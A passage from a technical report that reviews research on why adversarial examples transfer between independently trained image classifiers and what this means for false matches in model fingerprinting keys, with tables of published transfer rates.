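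The same algebra applies to keys, with the loss measured on the key label $t$ instead of the correct label. A targeted attack on $A$ moves the input in the direction that lowers $A$'s loss on $t$ fastest. This lowers $B$'s loss on $t$ by $\varepsilon$ times the length of $B$'s gradient for $t$ times the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients for $t$, so $B$'s loss falls only if the cosine is positive. With two classes, this condition is equivalent to the one for the correct label. With more classes the two conditions are separate, so an attack can transfer without producing a match.

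The formula does not explain why two networks with different random starting weights should have aligned gradients in the first place.

### Many shared directions, and boundaries close together

Separately trained networks may share weaknesses because each image has many adversarial directions, so any two networks are likely to have some in common. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to count these directions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). For each image, they collected as many mutually perpendicular changes as they could find, each of which fooled the source model within the budget.

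Pythagoras' theorem limits how many mutually perpendicular directions can each raise the loss enough. The squared cosines between the gradient and any such set of directions add up to at most 1, so if each direction needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them. At $\alpha = 0.3$, that is 11 directions. A vulnerable image, for which even a poorly aligned step is enough, has many more. Tramèr and colleagues show that one can always construct a set that reaches this limit, up to the number of pixels, and they used the construction as their attack.

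On MNIST digits, with changes of length 5, they found an average of 44.28 such directions for a small fully connected network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 directions also fooled a deeper network. Random changes within the space these directions span fooled the small network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%, so the adversarial examples form a connected region rather than isolated points.

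The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks. The source network had an average of 15.18 adversarial directions and only 2.24 of them transferred, although random changes from the space they span still fooled the second network 63% of the time. The experiment also allowed large changes. A change of length 5 on a 784-pixel image is typically 0.18 per pixel, three times as large as the changes in the original experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. The evidence that networks share many adversarial directions is therefore good for simple networks and large changes, but weaker for convolutional networks.

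If two models' boundaries lie close together along the line of an attack, an image that goes well past the first boundary will also cross the second. Like Waseda and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between the distances at which the two models change their answers. They measured it towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest image of another class, and towards a random input.

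For most pairs of models, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary in all three directions. In the adversarial direction, the average distance from the image to an undefended neural network's boundary was 1.64, and the average gap to a second undefended network's boundary was 0.32. A change of length 1.96 would typically cross both boundaries, and the attack used a change of length 5. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still well within the attack's range. Support vector machines were an exception. The gaps were much larger when they were the source models, and the researchers attributed this to how their implementation handled ten classes.

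These averages explain why the size of the change matters so much for a key. Many independent models still correctly classify an image that has only just crossed the source model's boundary, because it lies in the gap between that boundary and theirs. If the image is far beyond the source model's boundary, it has usually crossed theirs too.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the distance to the boundary grows smoothly as one adds perpendicular directions, with most of the growth in the first few. So there are other directions only somewhat less vulnerable than the most vulnerable one, which agrees with the earlier counts. The paper describes the boundaries of individual networks, whereas transfer depends on two networks.

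Tramèr and colleagues also made an attack without using any model. They computed the average images of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, then moved each digit a distance of 4 along the difference between the averages, towards the other class. People could still read the digits easily. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% in a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% in a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% in a convolutional network. The attack could exploit only the data, which the models had in common.

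### Fragile features in the training data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the data the centre of their explanation. By a feature they mean any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

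$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ within the budget. It is fragile, or "non-robust" in their terms, if the attacker can reverse the correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] < 0$$

A faint texture common in photographs of cats could be such a feature. It would help a network classify new photographs, but an attacker could erase it or add it to a picture of a dog without a person noticing.

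One explanation of transfer has four premises. Datasets contain fragile features that are useful on new images. Ordinary training makes networks rely on these features because it rewards accuracy, whether or not people can see the features that produce it. Networks trained separately on similar data learn similar fragile features. Attacks alter those features, so an attack on one network also affects the others.

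In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are useful on their own. They trained an ordinary classifier and used it to build a new training set. For each training image, they chose a target label, altered the image slightly so that the classifier returned that label, and stored the altered image under it. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might then be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

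| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the stricter test because all images of a given class, such as dogs, get the same wrong label. A network that learned to recognise the visible dogs would apply that wrong label to unaltered dog photographs in the test set and score below chance. The network trained on this version scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the small changes that also identifies the correct class in unaltered photographs.

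To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed-label training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that then scored higher on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. We would expect this if transfer comes from learning the same fragile features. However, the correlation covers only five architectures, and a more general resemblance to ResNet-50 could also produce it.

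### Objections to the relabelling experiment

One objection is that the small changes might contain traces of ordinary, visible features. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features, meaning features that no small change can reverse. On the CIFAR-10 set with random target labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so part of the accuracy in the middle row of the table comes from robust features. On the set with fixed labels, which is the stricter version of the experiment, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The objection therefore doesn't explain the stricter version's result, and Goh accepts that fragile features plausibly account for most of it.

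*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised a different objection by making adversarial examples that do not transfer. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 as the source and ten more from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack lowered the source's loss on the target label and the other ten networks' loss on the correct label. He then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples.

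| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Source returns the target label | New network returns the target label | Accuracy on true labels after training on the relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Non-transferring, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, Euclidean norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Non-transferring, Euclidean norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

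A network trained on the non-transferring examples learned only to associate their visible content with the wrong labels. So at least some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one network and, apart from their visible content, contain nothing another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that use fragile features.

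Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in their reply that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from fragile features. They also saw the result as support for their explanation of transfer. The examples that didn't transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful, and this case fell on the same trend line when the researchers added it to their comparison of architectures. The two sides largely agree on this point, and the evidence favours the narrower claim that fragile features explain the adversarial examples that transfer.

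Nakkiran counted a transfer only when the new network returned the chosen label, so the transfer rates in his table can be read as match rates for a key. With standard attacks, an independent network of the same design would have matched 52.1% or 82.5% of the key on average, depending on the norm and budget. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found a rate of at most 4% for single-network targeted attacks on ImageNet. Targeted labels can therefore transfer most of the time when there are few classes and the networks share a design, even though such labels look like a safe choice for a key. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples bring the match rate below 2%, well under the 10% that random guessing would give.

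Networks can also be vulnerable when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran made a dataset of almost entirely black or almost entirely white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 per pixel. He also trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel altered its predictions on nearly every test image, because its decision boundary had curved to fit the mislabelled images. Two networks can both be vulnerable for this reason without sharing any pattern that people would call a feature of the task.

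Researchers also disagree over whether fragile features should count as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes testing whether a network can learn good general representations of images from fragile features alone, which is a harder test than classification accuracy.

### A dataset on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which two accurate models are both vulnerable to small input changes, but adversarial examples do not transfer between them.

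A linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, both learned to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. More than 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then marked two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them values with opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly, since it is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. The quadratic model can compute that product and learned to rely on it. The linear model can only add up weighted pixel values, and neither pixel helps it distinguish the digits, because each is positive in some images of each digit and negative in the rest. It continued to use the shape of the digit.

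Both models remained easy to fool, but with different changes. Altering the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model and had no effect on the linear one. The usual small changes across the image fooled only the linear model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

So adversarial examples do not necessarily transfer between vulnerable models. Transfer depends on whether the models learn the same features, as the feature account predicts. However, the case is artificial, and only one of the two model types it compares can represent the decisive pattern. Two deep networks of the kinds developers normally use could both learn it. The example therefore gives an independent developer little reassurance about false matches between ordinary image classifiers.

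### How boundaries can differ while weaknesses are shared

Fingerprinting, by contrast, relies on each training run producing a different decision boundary. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists the main sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training images, the choice of data and the timing of parallel computations on graphics processors.

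Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured how much the boundaries differ. They took the plane through three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and compared the labels that two networks gave at 2,500 points on it. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images and averaged the share of points on which the networks agreed.

Separately trained networks of the same design agreed on 83.74% of points for ResNet-18, 80.92% for VGG, 75.13% for a small vision transformer and 66.51% for MLP-Mixer, an architecture without convolutions or attention. Wider convolutional networks agreed more. Different convolutional designs also had similar decision boundaries, but these differed considerably from those of the other families. Students trained by distillation resembled their teachers more than ordinarily trained networks with the same starting weights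 did, and a key has to detect this difference.

The study found more similarity than difference. Agreement was lowest when a fifth of the training labels were wrong and the network was just large enough to fit them all. The network's regions then broke into many small fragments that did not recur from one run to the next. Test error was also highest at that size, so developers would normally avoid it.

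These scores measure agreement on planes through real images, which include large areas far from any boundary, where networks easily agree. They do not measure how far apart the boundaries are in adversarial directions, so 84% agreement is weak evidence about the transfer rate. The networks still disagree on about one point in six, so a fingerprint that tells them apart is still possible.

Two linear classifiers can have substantially different boundaries and still be vulnerable to the same attacks. Suppose both boundaries pass through the centre of the input space, and the cosine between the classifiers' weight vectors is 0.3, as in the earlier example. The boundaries then meet at an angle of about 73 degrees. If inputs were spread evenly in every direction, the classifiers would disagree on 73/180, or about 40%, of them. But a step along the first classifier's weight vector still moves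 an input 0.3 times as far towards the second boundary as towards the first. If the input starts equally far from both boundaries, it crosses both after a step somewhat over 3.3 times as long as the one needed to cross the first.

Adversarial examples can transfer between two networks that only partly share an adversarial direction, provided the step is large enough. A fingerprint can still tell the same networks apart, because it relies on inputs that they label differently. A short step past the first decision boundary often lands where the networks disagree, and a longer step more often lands where both are wrong.

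### Transfer from the first steps of training

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks' adversarial directions align much earlier than we would expect if networks shared weaknesses because they learn the same features. In that case, the similarity should develop as they learn.

He trained two fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with different starting weights and different images in their first batches. After every update, he computed each network's adversarial direction for 100 test images and measured the angle between the two networks' directions. The average angle was close to 90 degrees before training, as for random directions, and under 40 degrees after a single update based on 128 images per network. Both networks still had 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. One began to improve at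 the third update and the other at the tenth. He saw the same effect in convolutional networks and in networks trained to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

BenShmuel traced the alignment to the first layer. Updates to different neurons' weights were separated by an average angle of about 73 to 76 degrees, compared with 89 expected by chance, both within each network and between the two. If the updates are large compared with the random starting weights, the two networks end up with related weight directions and therefore related adversarial directions. The effect was stronger with Adam, a common training method, than with plain gradient descent. Adam's first step changes nearly every weight by the same amount, while the first steps of plain gradient descent are usually smaller.

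Different images can produce similar updates because an update to a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs of different subjects share features such as smooth areas of similar brightness. Some of the early alignment may therefore come from the image statistics and the training method, before either network has learned anything useful about cats or dogs.

BenShmuel's measurements do not establish how often attacks transfer at this stage, because he recorded angles rather than error rates. He also converted every angle above 90 degrees to its supplement, so two exactly opposite directions would count as perfectly aligned, even though the gradient formula implies that an attack on one of those networks would make the other more accurate. He suggests that the early alignment could steer both networks towards similar solutions during the rest of training.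 If so, networks trained by independent developers get part of their resemblance from the first few batches, even when those batches share no images.

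## What raises and lowers the transfer rate

Measured transfer rates between image classifiers range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the networks, the attack and the attacker's goal. Comparing figures across studies is risky even when the set-ups look alike. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found that 49% of the examples made on ResNet-50 with a plain iterated attack also fooled DenseNet-121. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured 80% for the same two designs and the same limit on pixel changes, 16 out of 255. Both studies counted any wrong answer as a success. The trained weights may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues note that newer published weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the older ones. Isolating the effect of one factor requires keeping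 the others fixed, so the comparisons below stay within one study where possible.

### Similar architectures

Yu and colleagues made adversarial examples on seven networks and tested them on 18. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven source networks classified correctly. They then counted how many examples that fooled the source also made the second network give any wrong answer. The table gives plain averages for the iterated attack, excluding the source network.

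| Source | Convolutional networks fooled | Transformers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34% | 3% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 12% | 32% |

Examples transferred much better within a family than across families, but rates also varied widely within families. ResNet-50's examples fooled DenseNet-121, which also has connections that skip layers, 49% of the time, but fooled Inception-v3 12% of the time. Among transformers, the size of the patches the network cuts the image into mattered more than the size of the network.

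A network can misclassify many transferred examples without being similar to the network they were made on. Yu and colleagues' tests included spiking networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses. One of these misclassified 54% of the examples made on ResNet-50 and 57% of those made on ViT-B/16, although the two sources have little in common. It was probably easy to fool whatever the source. Both figures also include its ordinary errors, because the researchers hadn't checked that it classified the original photographs correctly.

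Stronger attacks narrow the gap in transfer rate between architecture families. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the plain iterated attack on ResNet-50 produced an average error rate of 29% in three other convolutional networks and 12% in four transformers. With OPS, the strongest attack in that benchmark, the averages were 99% and 95%. In the other direction, examples made on a ViT with TGR, an attack designed for transformers, fooled convolutional networks and other transformers equally often, at about 69%. These rates also count any wrong answer, including errors the networks would have made without an attack.

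A developer who trains a transformer is well protected against accidentally matching a key made on a convolutional network with a plain attack, but much less so if the accuser uses a stronger attack. Even so, few examples work on every kind of network. Only 0.1% of the examples that Yu and colleagues made on ResNet-50 with a plain attack fooled all 18 networks, and the best combination of source network and attack reached 5.56%.

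### Training data in common

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists overlapping training sets among the conditions that make transfer attacks effective. There is little evidence on the size of this effect. Zhao and colleagues observe that researchers rarely study transfer between classifiers trained on different datasets, and that most evaluations use only networks trained on ImageNet.

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST digits to compare the effects of shared training data and shared architecture. A network with the source network's training images but a different architecture misclassified 26% of the source's adversarial examples, compared with 6% for a network with the same architecture but none of those images. Training on separate data gave less protection when the perturbations were larger.

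The experiment had only one network in each position, counted any wrong answer as transfer, and took both halves of the data from the same collection, MNIST. Transfer would probably be lower between the models of two companies that photograph their own products, because their datasets would have less in common than two halves of MNIST. It would probably be higher between models trained on the same public dataset, because they would share training examples.

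### The size of the change

In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured transfer between pairs of networks with the same design and different starting weights, as a baseline for their defence. They ran the single-step attack on one of two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the attacked images on the other. The second network misclassified 6% of the unaltered images. On the attacked images, its error rate was 50% at a budget of 0.02 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), 77% at 0.06 and 91% at 0.6. Only the first two budgets are realistic, because the last allows each pixel to move by more than half its range.

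The same budget has very different effects on different tasks. With a budget of 0.06, adversarial examples transferred between two small networks trained on MNIST digits produced an error rate of only 4%.

These figures count any wrong answer over all the images. Most attacks in the evaluation by Yu and colleagues also transferred better with a larger budget. The exception was IR, which penalises interactions between the altered pixels, and whose examples transferred better to convolutional networks at 16 steps out of 255 than at 32. The ranking of the attacks also changed with the budget, so a comparison at one budget does not show which attack transfers best at another.

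### How far past the boundary

An attack can stop as soon as the source model's answer changes, or continue until the source model is confident in the wrong answer. Shumailov and colleagues tested both kinds, using DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the answer changes, and the C&W attack, which lets the user set a minimum confidence in the wrong answer. The results below are for the two MNIST networks.

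| Attack on the first network | Length of the change | First network wrong | Second network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.86 | 85% | 8% |
| C&W, no minimum confidence | 3.09 | 96% | 13% |
| C&W, confidence of at least 0.999 | 5.12 | 96% | 84% |

The two C&W attacks fooled the first network equally often and used the same step setting. Requiring high confidence raised the second network's error rate from 13% to 84%. It also made the change to the input about two thirds larger, so the increase could come from the larger change, the greater distance past the decision boundary, or both. The two usually go together in practice, because an attacker has to use some of the allowed change to move further past the boundary.

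Adversarial examples close to the decision boundary can still transfer. DeepFool's perturbations for CIFAR-10 were tiny, with an average length of 0.16 for ResNet-18 and 0.20 for a smaller convolutional network, MCifarNet. The second ResNet-18 misclassified 12% of the examples, not far above its ordinary error rate, but the second MCifarNet misclassified 73%. Anyone who makes a key from examples near the boundary should therefore test it on independently trained networks.

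### More steps on one network

An iterated attack can overfit to its source network, much as a network can overfit to its training images. The later steps exploit details of the source's decision boundary that other networks do not have. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, replacing a single step with ten smaller ones raised the success rate on the source, ResNet-50, from 49% to nearly 100%, but reduced the average error rate of the seven other networks from 28.5% to 19.6%.

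Zhao and colleagues plotted the transfer rate against the number of steps for 18 iterated attacks. The attacks with momentum reached their best transfer rate within ten steps, and more steps sometimes lowered it. Attacks of other types were still improving after ten steps, where many earlier evaluations had stopped, so those evaluations underrated them. The researchers recommend publishing the whole curve for each attack.

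Targeted attacks need more steps than untargeted ones. Wang and colleagues allow them 300 steps instead of ten. But more steps alone are not enough. In targeted tests by Zhao and colleagues, two of the three momentum attacks never made other networks return the chosen label more than 3% of the time, and their rates also fell after a peak. The third, PI, reached 9.4%.

### Why attacking several models helps

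An attacker can reduce overfitting by using several source models. The ensemble objective is a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, L_k(x+\delta,\, y), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss of the $k$th source model, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\delta$ is a single change that has to work on all $K$ models. A targeted attack minimises the same sum with the chosen label $t$ in place of $y$. Some versions average the models' probabilities or raw scores instead of their losses.

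Each step follows the weighted average of the models' gradients. The parts that the gradients have in common add up, and the parts that belong to one model partly cancel. As a simple example, suppose that all gradients are equally long, that any two of them have a cosine of 0.3, and that the parts they do not share are perpendicular to each other. The average of $K$ gradients then has the following cosine with the gradient of a new model:

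$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3 + 0.7/K}}$$

The cosine is 0.30 with one source model, 0.44 with four and 0.49 with ten, and it cannot exceed 0.55 with any number of sources. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models. Source models that share idiosyncratic features with each other but not with the new model would raise the cosine less.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples made with momentum on ResNet-50 alone produced an average error rate of 23% in four transformers. The average rose to 54% when the researchers attacked ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks together. Ghost Networks, a method that replaces the separate models with many randomly altered versions of a source model, reached only 25%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity among the versions, which fits the reasoning about gradients.

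All these rates count any wrong answer as a success. When the target model had to give a specific wrong label, the plain ensemble attack succeeded at most 0.9% of the time on any of the four transformers. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that ensembles made targeted attacks transfer much better, but they tested only convolutional networks. Combining several models from one family does not seem to make a chosen label transfer to another family.

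### Altered inputs and smoother gradients

Averaging over altered copies of the image has a similar effect and needs only one source model. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the objective as an average over random alterations $T$, such as resizing or shifting the picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\,L\left(T(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

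A change that fools the source only when every pixel is in exactly the right place will fail on many of the altered copies and contribute little to the average, so the changes that remain are those that work under many conditions. Each alteration followed by the source can also be thought of as a slightly different model, which makes the average act as an ensemble that needs no additional trained models.

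In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding random resizing and padding (a method called DI or DIM) to the momentum attack raised the average error rate of the seven other networks from 34% to 51%. Results differ on which alteration of the picture works best. Wang and colleagues found a higher error rate on VGG-16 with Admix, which blends in a little of another picture, than with resizing (80% versus 71%). Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on VGG-19, with 84% for Admix and 99% for resizing.

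The number of altered copies per step probably explains much of this disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues gave every method in this group the same number. Their results for examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50 show how an unequal comparison can mislead. VT, which adds random noise, reached 68.6% with 20 copies and appeared to beat resizing, which reached 65.4% with one copy. With 20 copies, resizing reached 76.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute resizing's success to the variety it creates, since it changed the source model's top score far more than the other alterations did. But examples made by shifting the picture transferred almost as well, even though shifting changed that score by less than a hundredth as much, so variety in this sense cannot be the whole explanation.

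Other attacks smooth the gradient. Momentum averages over earlier steps, and some methods average the gradients at several points near the current image. Both make the attack less likely to end on a narrow peak of the source's loss. Two networks have their narrow peaks in different places, but their broad regions of high loss are more likely to overlap. MEF, the best attack of this kind in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, explicitly searches for these broad, flat regions. It produced an average error rate of 87% in the seven other networks, compared with 34% for momentum alone.

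An attacker can also smooth the source model. IAA replaces the activation function in a ResNet-50 with a smoother one and adjusts how strongly each block contributes. In the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, this raised DenseNet-121's error rate on the transferred examples from 79.6% to 99.5%. The modified ResNet-50 classified only 34.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly, down from 100%, so a model doesn't have to be accurate to be a good source of transferable examples.

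### A chosen label, and how many labels there are

Wang and colleagues ran several methods with both goals on ResNet-50. For each of the five methods they class as input transformations, the table gives the average over the same seven other networks.

| Method | Any wrong label | The chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% |
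| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% |

The targeted versions had 30 times as many steps but still transferred less than the untargeted ones. Zhao and colleagues explain that many directions lead to some wrong answer, and even a random one may, whereas a targeted change has to add features of one particular class. For four of the five methods, the chosen label transferred a fifth to a third as often as any wrong label. The fifth method, L2T, learns which combination of alterations to use at each step, and its transfer rate was only slightly lower for the chosen label.

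Targeted transfer rates were close to zero for most networks in the older evaluation by Yu and colleagues, which drew target labels at random from the 999 wrong ones.

The number of classes mainly affects whether two fooled networks agree. The ten-class networks of Waseda and colleagues agreed far more often than the ImageNet networks of Liu, Chen and colleagues. But going from ten classes to a thousand does not multiply the plausible wrong answers by a hundred, because most of the other classes look nothing like the picture. Two networks choosing at random among $m$ equally likely wrong labels would agree once in $m$ times. VGG-16 and the networks its examples fooled agreed 17% to 23% of the time, about what random choice among four to six labels would give. The class count alone is a poor guide to the match rate, since a classifier with a thousand similar classes, such as bird species,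 might have more plausible errors per image than one with a thousand unrelated classes.

### Robust training on either side

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool. Springer and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a slightly robust network is also a better source of transferable examples. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of the method, RFA2 and RFA, against the plain iterated attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. They also recorded how often each second network misclassified the unaltered photographs. All the figures count any wrong answer.

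| Second network | Unaltered photographs | Ordinary source | RFA2 | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 99.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 0.0% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 68.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.0% | 43.6% | 89.2% | 81.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.3% | 21.2% | 63.1% | 73.3% |
| Adversarially trained (AT) | 22.2% | 22.1% | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Adversarially trained (AT2) | 23.0% | 61.2% | 67.6% | 87.3% |

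RFA2 improved transfer to every network in the table, and doubled or tripled the error rates of Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16. RFA did slightly worse than the ordinary source network on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 but much better on the adversarially trained networks. This pattern would be consistent with RFA using a more robust source network than RFA2. The researchers attribute RFA's weaker results to differences in how robust and ordinary networks represent images.

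When the source was ordinary and AT was the second model, AT misclassified no more of the adversarial examples than of the unaltered photographs. AT2 misclassified 61.2% of the adversarial examples and 23.0% of the unaltered photographs, so adversarial training does not guarantee resistance at this budget. AT did not resist adversarial examples from a robust source, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reported that robust classifiers share sensitivities, which would lead one to expect this transfer.

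Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network with the strongest recent attacks can also fool adversarially trained networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of the images under weak attacks, though it would probably have made most of these errors without an attack. Under OPS, it misclassified 61%. More surprisingly, OPS made the same network return the chosen label on 45% of the images, almost twice the attack's average for ordinary networks. Robust networks ignore many faint patterns, so an attack may have to add clearer features of the target class, which a second robust network would also recognise. That explanation is a guess, but the 45% figure means that a robustly trained independent model can match nearly half of some keys.

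### An internal key in each network

The factors so far are mostly side effects of how developers build their models, but Shumailov and colleagues tried to make networks differ on purpose. Their system, Sitatapatra, builds a secret set of numbers into each network during training. They call this set a key, by analogy with cryptography. This report calls it an "internal key" to distinguish it from a key made of test inputs.

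The internal key controls two components, a detector and a guard. The detector applies a secret polynomial to the signals leaving each layer and checks whether the result satisfies an inequality, which in one setting was $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$. Training penalizes the network whenever a signal breaks the inequality, so the network learns to process ordinary images without breaking it. An adversarial example tends to produce unusually strong signals, which break the inequality and raise an alarm. The guard amplifies some of a layer's channels and suppresses others, using scaling factors drawn at random from the internal key. Networks with different internal keys should therefore settle on different solutions, with different gradients.

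The researchers made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another of the same design with a different internal key. They tuned the detectors to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images. The table compares the results with those for pairs without internal keys. "Confident C&W" is the version of the C&W attack that requires a confidence of 0.999.

| Network and attack | Second network wrong, no internal keys | Second network wrong, different internal keys | Examples detected |
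|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits), confident C&W | 84% | 70% | 16% |
| MCifarNet, DeepFool | 73% | 24% | 1% |
| MCifarNet, confident C&W | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| ResNet-18, DeepFool | 12% | 23% | 8% |
| ResNet-18, confident C&W | 90% | 84% | 99% |

The internal keys prevented most of DeepFool's transfer between the MCifarNets, but the error rate of the second ResNet-18 rose, possibly because DeepFool needed changes about five times as large for the ResNet-18 with an internal key. Confident examples transferred about as well as before on both CIFAR-10 networks, so the defence against them depends on the detector, which caught nearly all of them. On ResNet-18, however, the detector caught only 8% of DeepFool's examples and about 1% of those from the smallest single-step attack. Shumailov and colleagues write that Sitatapatra detects over 95% of all adversarial examples on this network, but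 their measurements support that only for the C&W attacks.

The choice of internal keys also affects the transfer rate. Examples made on a network with the polynomial condition $2x^2 + 4x + 5 < 6$ transferred almost fully to one with $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$, but not in the other direction. Stricter conditions improved detection but made training harder, which limits how many usefully different networks a manufacturer can produce. The examples differed enough between networks that a simple classifier could often identify which of four networks had produced a given example, with a precision of about 90% for the two most distinctive networks under the single-step attack.

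The inventors ran these tests themselves on small networks and counted any wrong answer. Both networks had an internal key. A manufacturer can arrange that for its own devices, but an owner worried about false matches can't control how independent developers train their networks. The tests don't show whether an internal key in the source model alone would reduce transfer to ordinary networks.

### The factors compared

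The effect sizes below come from the comparisons above and apply only to those networks and budgets. The evidence ratings are judgements of how strongly the evidence supports the direction of each effect.

| Factor | Direction | Size of effect | Answers counted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture family | Raises transfer | From ResNet-50, 34% within the family and 3% to transformers; almost no gap with the strongest attack | Any wrong | Strong for plain attacks |
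| Shared training data | Raises it | 26% with the same images, 6% with separate ones | Any wrong | Weak: one small experiment on digits |
| Larger budget | Raises it | 50% to 77% when the budget triples | Any wrong | Strong, with a rare exception |
| Further past the boundary | Raises it | 13% to 84% when the source must be confident | Any wrong | Moderate: the changes were also longer |
| More steps on one source | Lowers it for the plain attack, compared with a single step | 28.5% to 19.6% | Any wrong | Moderate: depends on the attack |
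| Several source models | Raises it | 23% to 54% on transformers | Any wrong | Strong; much weaker for chosen labels |
| Altered inputs | Raises it | 34% to 51% with resizing | Any wrong | Strong; the ranking of methods is disputed |
| Search for flat regions | Raises it | 34% to 87% | Any wrong | Moderate: one benchmark |
| A chosen label | Lowers it | 96.5% to 23.7% for OPS, 85.5% to 77.6% for L2T | Any wrong against chosen | Strong |
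| More classes | Lowers agreement between fooled models | Most errors shared with 10 classes, 12% to 40% with 1,000 | Same wrong | Weak: other conditions differed |
| Slightly robust source | Raises it | 44% to 89% on Inception-v3 | Any wrong | Moderate: one evaluation, several second networks |
| Robust second model | Lowers it | No rise above ordinary errors in one network, a rise of 38 points in another | Any wrong | Moderate: fails against robust sources and the strongest attacks |
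| Different internal keys | Lowers it in some cases | 73% to 24% at best, no gain or a loss at worst | Any wrong | Weak: the inventors' own tests |

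## How transfer produces a false match

More transfer can make a false match more likely when the key labels are the source model's wrong answers, as in an ordinary fingerprint, and less likely when they are the correct answers, as in some watermarks.

| Independent model's answer to an example that fooled the source | Key label is the source's wrong answer | Key label is the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
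| Correct class | No match | Match |
| Same wrong class as the source | Match | No match |
| Another wrong class | No match | No match |

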